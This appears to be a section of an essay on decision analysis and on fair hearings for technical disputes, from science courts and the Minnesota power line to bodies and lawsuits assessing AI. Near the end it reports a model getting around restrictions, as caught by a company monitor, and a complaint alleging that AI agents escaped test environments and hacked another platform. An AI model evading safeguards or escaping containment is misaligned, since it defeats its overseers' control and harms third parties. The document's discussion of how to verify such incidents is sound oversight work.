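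Suppose a safety test gives a warning for 90 percent of dangerous systems and 40 percent of safe ones. A regulator who starts with a 20 percent estimate that a system is dangerous would raise it to 36 percent after a warning and lower it to 4 percent after a clean result. The two results are equally likely. If the harm is 20 times the policy's cost, *C*, the threshold for adopting the policy is 10 percent. Without the test, the regulator adopts the policy, for an expected net benefit of *C*. With the test, the regulator adopts it only after a warning, when the expected net benefit is 2.6*C*. The net benefit after a clean result is zero, so the average is 1.3*C* and the test is worth up to 0.3*C*.

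A regulator who starts at 1 percent would move to 2.2 percent after a warning or 0.17 percent after a clean result. Both are below the 10 percent threshold, so the same test is worth nothing to this regulator, who would not adopt the policy either way. If the harm were 2,000 times the cost, the threshold would be 0.1 percent and the test would be worthless to both regulators, because both would adopt the policy whatever the result.

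The same reasoning shows which forecasts Rao and Lind should check. Rao would switch from public to vetted release if the forecast for public release rose from 30 break-ins to more than 36. Lind would switch from holding the model back to vetted release if the forecast for vetted release fell from 6 break-ins to fewer than 4. If better forecasts came out at 40 and 3, both would choose vetted release without changing their values. A study that could only move the forecast for public release to between 25 and 35 would not affect Rao's choice.

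This test can be too strict if someone applies it to only one decision. Findings that would not change this year's decision may change next year's, and a skeptic may want a study because someone else is making the decision. The calculation should include both possibilities, but whoever proposes the research should say which later decision, or whose decision, it could change.

### Values without a common scale

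Many people object to putting patients' privacy and a company's costs on one scale. When Dawes proposed a points system for cutting fellowships at the University of Oregon in 1970, a colleague replied that "you can't systemize human judgment." The committee adopted such a system six months later because it had decided that cutting people's funding by intuition was politically and ethically impossible.

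The usual defense is that any choice implies a trade-off, so it is better to state it. This is fair when people are willing to trade but dislike saying so. It doesn't apply to someone like Lind, who may think it wrong to endanger hospitals for other people's benefit without their consent, whatever the numbers. A weight misrepresents that view, because a large enough benefit can outweigh any weight. It is better to record the view as a rule that excludes some options, then score the rest. If hospitals would accept a vetted release but not a public one, the rule would leave Rao and Lind only two options to compare.

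Not every decision needs weights. An analyst can remove the options that are worse than another option on every outcome, as all but eight of Denver's bullets were, and show officials how the rest differ. The officials still have to choose, but nobody has to state publicly how much weight privacy should get.

### Who benefits and who is harmed

A total can look good even when one group gets the benefits and another gets the harm. In the software case, small firms gain protection and patients lose their privacy. According to Dhami and Mumpower, Hammond later argued that when officials must act under uncertainty, their mistakes will sometimes favor one group over another, and that nobody can fully avoid this injustice.

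Analysts can score each group's outcomes separately to show how benefits and harms are distributed. They can also collect each group's weights and check whether any option does well under all of them. Vetted release is second on both Rao's list and Lind's, which makes it an obvious candidate for a compromise. Compensation might also help, for example if the company paid for better security at hospitals. But no formula can establish that patients should accept a risk to benefit firms they have never heard of, and averaging everyone's weights will favor whichever group has more participants.

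### Weights that shift with framing

People may weight outcomes differently when a question mentions "lives saved" instead of "deaths", or when an analyst splits one outcome into two. The two nearly identical harms in Denver show how a list of outcomes can partly determine the weights before anyone discusses them.

An analyst can check the weights by estimating them a second way. Hammond's followers ask people to judge each of many cases as a whole, then use regression to estimate how much each feature counted. In an early study of clinicians who estimated patients' intelligence from a psychological test, such models' predictions for new patients had a median correlation of 0.85 with the clinicians' judgments. Rao could rate 30 imaginary releases this way, and the analyst could compare the implied weights with the ones Rao stated.

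The other check is to see how far the weights can move before the choice changes. If cost keeps its weight of 0.1, public release comes first when the weight on protecting firms is above 0.55, vetted release when it is between 0.35 and 0.55, and holding the model when it is below 0.35. If one wording gives Rao a weight of 0.6 and another gives 0.5, the choice depends on the wording, and Rao should know that before choosing. If the two wordings give 0.8 and 0.6, the difference doesn't matter, because public release comes first either way.

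### Tiny chances of enormous harm

A very large harm can dominate the calculation even when it is very unlikely. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and halve a one-in-a-million chance that AI kills all eight billion people. On average it would prevent 4,000 deaths at $2.5 million each, well below the $10 million or more that American agencies will usually spend to prevent a death. If the chance is instead one in 100 million, the rule would prevent an average of 40 deaths at $250 million each. No available evidence can show which probability is closer to the truth, so the calculation can justify either adopting or rejecting the rule.

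Restrictions can also cause unlikely but enormous harms of their own. Somebody could argue that delaying AI has a one-in-a-million chance of letting a dictator take control of it, and the same arithmetic would then count against the restriction. Leaving out such possibilities doesn't avoid the problem, because it treats their probability as zero.

The threshold is more useful here than the expected value. At $10 million per death prevented, the rule is worth its cost if the chance of extinction is above one in four million. An adjudicator can report that threshold, state that nobody can tell whether the actual chance is above or below it, and ask officials to use another principle. They might set a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe, or prefer measures that are worth having for other reasons. Listing catastrophic deaths separately from financial losses also helps, since the Delphi study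 of 272 experts showed how much confusion a combined scale can cause.

### Exaggeration and wishful estimates

Participants who understand the method can exploit it. If Rao and Lind report their weights honestly and an analyst averages them, protecting firms gets a weight of 0.45 and vetted release wins. If Rao falsely reports 0.9 for protecting firms and nothing for break-ins, the average becomes 0.6 and public release wins. Lind can cancel this out by exaggerating as much in the other direction, but then the analyst learns nothing from either of them. In a larger group, taking the median for each outcome limits the damage, because someone whose weight is above the median cannot raise it by reporting a higher one.

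People can also distort the facts, with or without meaning to. Smart and colleagues warn that their results would look the same if gun experts had adjusted their estimates to fit the policies they already liked. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes an experiment in which 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it read two invented studies, one finding that it deterred murder and one finding that it did not. The researchers swapped the studies' methods for half the students. Students thought better of the study that supported their view, whichever method it used. In another experiment, experts reviewing a paper were more likely to notice an accidental typing error in it when they disliked its results.

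Hammond and Adelman's division of labor gives some protection, since experts who don't know the weights can't easily tell which estimate will produce the choice they prefer. It gives little protection when there are only three options and everybody knows which one each expert supports. Having experts commit to a method before they see any results helps, as does keeping a record of their forecasts so that others can check them later. Weights can't be checked this way, because no later event can show that Lind was wrong to value one hospital break-in as equivalent to 667 firms.

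## Who should hear the dispute and on what terms

In Denver, two psychologists organized the argument over bullets and the city council settled it. Disputes over AI often lack an organizer whom both sides trust, and several governments may claim the authority to decide. One of the best-known ways of hearing disputes like these is a court with scientists as judges.

### Kantrowitz's science court

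The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed the science court in 1967. He distrusted the committees that advised governments on science because their members often had fixed opinions and little public accountability. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) explains that Kantrowitz wanted to separate the scientific part of a decision from the moral and political part, stop the same people from both arguing and judging a case, and publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a standing group of judges.

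The next year, a task force under President Ford, chaired by Kantrowitz, turned this into a procedure. The court would choose an advocate for each side from groups that applied. The advocates would list their factual claims, and a referee would find out which ones the other side accepted. The advocates would then argue about the rest and cross-examine each other in front of the judges, who would be scientists from neighboring fields able to follow the evidence but with no part in the dispute. The judges would write a report, with no legal force, listing the agreed statements, their findings on the disputed ones, and the points on which the evidence allowed no finding.

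The judges would not rule on policy. *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993) gives the example of radiation from power plants. The judges might decide whether a given dose would cause a certain number of cancers, but not whether that number was acceptable in return for the electricity. Allan Mazur, a sociologist, had independently suggested a similar procedure and served on the task force.

About 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Virginia in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, its most famous critic, eventually endorsed a trial run. But Jimmy Carter replaced Ford as president four months later, and the government never held one.

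Critics objected to almost every part of the procedure. The physicist Barry Casper argued that choosing which factual questions matter already depends on values. Others doubted that anyone who understood a technical dispute well enough to judge it would still be neutral, or feared that a "supreme court" of science would silence minority views. The legal scholar Abraham Sofaer thought adversarial hearings were better at treating people fairly than at finding the truth.

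Casper's objection is the hardest to answer. A court that ruled on whether AI helps novices make viruses could get every fact right and still miss the danger from trained biologists. Kantrowitz replied in *The Separation of Facts and Values* (1995) that "you can better separate facts and values if you try." He also proposed that any scientist who advises the public on policy should be ready to answer expert opponents' questions in public. That rule is sensible, but his essay is a poor example of the separation, since much of it attacks Al Gore's environmental politics.

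### The Minnesota power line

The only serious attempt to hold a science court on an ongoing public dispute was in Minnesota. In the 1970s, two groups of electric cooperatives planned a high-voltage line from North Dakota across Minnesota farmland. Farmers along the route feared for their health and their land. A state agency held hearings and rejected claims that the line would harm people's health, according to MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset* (2020). In September 1977, the state's supreme court unanimously upheld the project.

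Governor Rudy Perpich then tried to arrange a science court. Helland (1978) describes the talks in *Chronology of Power Line Controversy*, a memo for state legislators. On November 19, representatives of the protesters agreed to take part without insisting that construction stop. On November 30, the cooperatives refused and suggested a scientific advisory committee instead. On December 19, Perpich announced that the cooperatives had agreed to the court. The next day, the protesters decided not to support it unless construction stopped. They did not attend the January 17 meeting, which was meant to start choosing people to run the case, and the court never sat.

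In *Farmers Topple Towers* (Tripp, 1980), Alice Tripp, one of the protesting farmers, explains why they refused to take part in the court. It would have had no legal power and would have considered only health and safety, while the farmers also questioned the route, the secrecy of the planning and whether anyone needed the line. Construction would have continued during the hearing, so the line would have been up by the time the judges reported. Tripp doesn't mention that the protesters' representatives had at first agreed to let construction continue.

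The cooperatives had committed to fixing any hazard discovered, even if that meant dismantling the line. Their construction permit and the supreme court's decision also required this, and they repeated the commitment to legislators on January 25. But the farmers may have doubted that anyone would take down a finished power line. By 1980, according to Tripp, protesters had toppled 13 of its towers.

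Kantrowitz blamed the failure on timing, because the dispute was so far advanced. In *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, Banks (1980) concludes that such a court could help with narrow regulatory questions on which scientists disagree, but not once the controversy has reached the public. The sequence of events supports both of them, and also suggests that the two sides needed to agree at the start on what would happen while the hearing was under way and what would follow from each finding. Pausing construction would have cost the cooperatives money, but without a pause the hearing was nearly worthless to the farmers. A hearing about an AI model would raise the same problem if the company could publish the model before the judges reported.

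Kantrowitz claimed some success elsewhere. He said that the threat of a science court brought experts together to discuss routine breast X-rays for women under 50, and that professional societies then changed their advice.

### Mazur as referee

Mazur tested the referee's part of the procedure in a separate dispute over power lines in New York State. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, which he wrote with two of the experts involved, Marino and Becker, describes the test. Marino and Becker had argued at public hearings that fields from the lines could be hazardous, and four other experts had argued that they were not. The two sides had disagreed since 1974 with almost no direct contact.

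Mazur wrote to all of them and asked for lists of disputed facts. Only Marino and Becker produced one. It made three claims:

1. Fields of this type can cause biological effects in people.
2. The fields from high-voltage lines are likely to do so.
3. Nobody can show that any such effect is harmless.

The other side replied that these claims were vague and untestable because almost anything could count as a biological effect, "likely" had no definition, and refuting the first claim would mean proving that no effect was possible. Marino and Becker then wrote a new list, predicting that people exposed to the field of a 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would be more likely than unexposed people to differ in growth, signs of stress, heart and nervous system function, and behavior. For each, they named things researchers could measure, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time.

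This was much better, because a study comparing the two groups could count against it. Two of the opposing experts found it specific enough to say they disagreed. Another still thought it almost impossible to judge, because it did not give the strength of the field and because Marino and Becker could always ask for other measurements if the named ones showed nothing. The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Marino and Becker had thought one opponent considered biological effects from such weak fields impossible, but he told Mazur he did not.

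Many claims about AI have the same fault as that first list. For example, "AI can help terrorists make a virus" is nearly impossible to refute. A referee could ask its supporters for a testable prediction instead, such as that a specific group of novices using a specific model will complete a set of laboratory tasks at least twice as often as a group without the model.

From this and a few university hearings that Kantrowitz ran on subjects such as toxic waste and missile defense, Mazur concluded that factual questions are easy to isolate in practice. Opponents disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had expected, and existing data could not resolve any of the disagreements that remained. Mazur decided that the court did not need judges, since they would only report that nobody knew. A referee could help the two sides write down which facts they agreed on and which they did not.

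That conclusion goes too far for some disputes. The argument over how ProPublica chose its two-year sample of defendants had an answer that a judge could have given. When nobody knows the answer but one side keeps claiming to know it, judges may also be useful for saying publicly that nobody does.

A referee also needs both sides' trust and cannot make anyone cooperate. Mazur presented himself to the experts as nonpartisan, but he was a leading supporter of the science court, so he had a reason to want the trial to succeed. He later published the results with one side's experts. He says he acted independently of them during the exchange, and nothing in the account suggests otherwise, but the other side could reasonably have objected if the stakes had been higher. Letting each side choose its own referee, or letting either side reject a shared one, would reduce this problem.

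The experts who thought the lines safe refused to go on to a debate. One feared that it would give Marino's arguments credibility they did not deserve. In every trial, Mazur found that the side losing the policy fight wanted a hearing and the winning side had to be pushed into one. This was true in Minnesota at first, when the protesters had just lost in court and the cooperatives refused a hearing. But the protesters also walked away once they decided that the hearing could not change the outcome.

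### Pamuk's citizen jury

The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk wants to revive the science court but drop its separation of facts from values. She thinks that people cannot sensibly debate the science apart from the policy it is meant to inform, and that a court made up only of scientists is elitist. In the Undark interview *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, she describes a court that would take up a policy question, such as whether a pandemic lockdown should be strict or looser. Scientists would defend each option and question each other in public. A jury of randomly selected citizens, who would bring their own political beliefs, would then choose between the two.

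Pamuk gives the American advice on masks in early 2020 as an example of what this could prevent. Officials all said that masks did not help, although scientists were debating the question in private. When the advice changed that April, many people did not trust the new advice. She accepts that watching scientists disagree may lead some people to ignore them, but thinks it also shows how narrow the disagreement is. She also admits that the court would need a public that understands science better.

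Her version deals with Casper's objection, because the jurors can consider whatever they think matters. Like Sarewitz, who wanted people to argue about values before turning to the science, she brings values into the open. But the verdict would be hard to interpret. If a jury rejected a lockdown, nobody could tell whether it doubted that the lockdown would save lives or thought that saving them did not justify locking down. Asking jurors for their forecasts and their reasons separately would help.

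Limiting the jury to two options also gives a lot of power to whoever picks them. In the software case, a jury offered only a public release or a year's delay could not have chosen the vetted release, the obvious compromise between Rao and Lind.

### Rechecking the Six Cities study

Sometimes the dispute is over whether to believe one study. In 1993, Dockery, Pope and colleagues reported in *An Association between Air Pollution and Mortality in Six U.S. Cities* that they had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, they found a death rate 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. EPA relied on this study and a larger one from the American Cancer Society when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups demanded the raw data. The Harvard researchers, who had promised the participants confidentiality,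 would not release it publicly.

Harvard instead turned to the Health Effects Institute, a research body that EPA and the motor industry fund jointly so that neither controls it. The institute chose a new team, led by Daniel Krewski, and gave it access to the original records under rules that protected the participants. The team checked samples of the data against the questionnaires and death certificates, repeated the original analysis, and then analyzed the data in many other ways.

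Krewski, Burnett and colleagues published the results in 2000. They put the difference in death rates at 28 percent, close to the original 26. The link between fine particles and deaths held up under most of the alternative analyses and was stronger among people with less education. In the Cancer Society's data, they also found a link between sulfur dioxide and deaths, which the original researchers had not emphasized.

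The reanalysis largely settled whether the Harvard team had made a serious error or had found the effect only by choosing a convenient method. It could not prove that particles caused the deaths, since the new team used the same observations. It also left open how strict the limit should be, which EPA and the courts had to decide. The demand for the data continued. In 2021 EPA adopted a rule giving less weight to studies whose data were not available for others to check, and a federal court threw it out within weeks.

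### Negotiating over drinking water

The National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* (Stern and Fineberg, 1996) warns that a technically sound study may be useless because it answers a question that the people affected never asked. It recommends an "analytic-deliberative" process, in which officials, experts and affected groups first discuss what they need to know. Analysts then study those questions, and the participants discuss the findings, which may lead to more analysis. The 1976 task force would have kept policy out of the hearings, whereas this process lets analysis and deliberation shape each other.

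A negotiation over American drinking water in 1992 and 1993 worked in roughly this way. Chlorine kills germs in water but reacts with natural material to form chemicals that may cause cancer. A stricter limit on those chemicals could lead suppliers to disinfect less. The EPA brought together water suppliers, state and local officials, environmentalists and consumer groups. During the talks, technical advisers worked out the likely effects of different limits.

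The participants could not agree on how large the cancer risk was, so they agreed to proceed in two stages. EPA would first lower the limit for trihalomethanes, the main group of chemicals, from 100 to 80 micrograms per liter. Large suppliers would meanwhile collect data on germs and chemicals in their water, and everyone would consider a stricter limit later. When EPA issued the second stage in 2006, it kept the limit at 80 but required each testing location to meet it on its own yearly average. Suppliers had previously averaged their results across the whole system, which could hide high levels in some neighborhoods.

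The talks settled what to do next and what to measure, but not how many cancers the chemicals cause. Agreement was possible without that number partly because a limit on chemicals in water can change every few years. The process is slow, and groups with paid staff can attend more meetings than groups without. It would be better suited to questions such as which incidents AI companies should have to report than to an urgent decision about one model.

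### Bodies that assess AI

No existing body does everything that these models require of a fair hearing, but several do part of it.

| | Who appoints it | What it can see | Facts or policy | How it records dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The UK government chose the chair, Yoshua Bengio; about 30 countries and several international organizations nominate advisers | Mainly published research | Facts, without recommendations | Describes disagreements in the text |
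| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly appoints 40 members recommended by the Secretary-General | Existing research | Facts relevant to policy, without prescriptions | Publishes a joint report, in which it can describe disagreements |
| Government institutes, such as Britain's AISI | The government employs the staff | Models before release, where developers agree | Test results; AISI is not a regulator | Normally publishes one institutional account |
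| External auditors | The companies they audit | What the law, or the company, lets them see | Whether a company meets set standards | Depends on rules for their reports |

The two international reports come closest to the task force's list of agreed and disputed facts. Their authors come from many countries and do not work for one side. But the authors depend heavily on what companies have published. They can cite the finding from Anthropic's monitoring that a model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of its responses, but they cannot recount the cases themselves. A joint report also tends toward wording that every author can accept. Readers would learn more if authors who disagreed with an important finding gave their own estimate and reasons beside it.

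Government institutes can test a model themselves, which is a large advantage. But their access depends on developers' goodwill, so an institute may hesitate to publish something that would end that access. They also answer to governments that may want AI companies to succeed.

Auditors may see more than any of the others. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026, under which they are to hire outside auditors by December 31. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) adds that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their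 auditors before those standards are finished.

An audit can establish whether a company did what it promised, such as running a test before release, but not whether the promise was good enough. An auditor paid by the company also has a reason to avoid offending it, which is a familiar problem in financial accounting. Financial auditors who are not satisfied can at least say so in a qualified opinion that investors read, and AI audits would need a rule that lets auditors do the same.

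The Health Effects Institute is a possible model for giving researchers access to company records while keeping them independent. AI companies and a government could pay equally into a fund. A board that neither controlled could then choose researchers to recheck disputed figures from the original records, while protecting users' private details. The researchers might start with the 0.01 percent rate by drawing a new sample of responses and counting what the monitor had missed. This would work only if companies could not veto the choice of researchers or the publication of results.

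### What a court can decide

An ordinary court has powers that none of these bodies has. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists five allegedly unlawful practices from the complaint, including building AI that improves itself and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by November 13.

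If the case survives the companies' early attempts to have it dismissed, the nonprofits can demand internal records and question executives under oath, which could settle disputes about past events. For example, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. A court can also decide whether the conduct was illegal and issue an order binding the companies, which the science court in Minnesota could not have done.

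A court is less well placed to judge forecasts. The complaint relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as the statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI's future has about a 25 percent chance of going "really, really badly". The nonprofits can use that statement against Anthropic. But it gives no date, and "really badly" could cover outcomes much less severe than the death of everyone on Earth, which the complaint also discusses. Cross-examination could establish what Amodei meant, but not whether 25 percent is right. The judge could appoint a neutral expert, but the expert would face the same lack of data.

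The court would also have to make a value judgment. The complaint accuses the companies of creating a public nuisance, according to a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). To decide whether something is a nuisance, California judges weigh the seriousness of the harm against the social value of the conduct. One judge would therefore decide how much risk is worth accepting, based on evidence from the two sides. People who are not parties to the case, such as patients who might benefit from AI research, have no right to be heard by the court as they could be by a legislature. California judges can also decline to issue an order under the unfair practices law if it would involve them in complex policy decisions that belong to lawmakers or regulators.

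Any order would bind only the companies in the case, so developers elsewhere could carry on. OpenAI made a similar point about a lawsuit by Florida, saying that rules should cover the whole industry, not one company.

Other plaintiffs have asked for less than a complete halt. Florida wants a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight states want to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. These orders might be easier to grant but harder to enforce. Somebody would have to choose the overseer in Florida's case. In the states' case, the two sides would have to agree on what "aligned" means and which test would show it, or leave the judge to decide.
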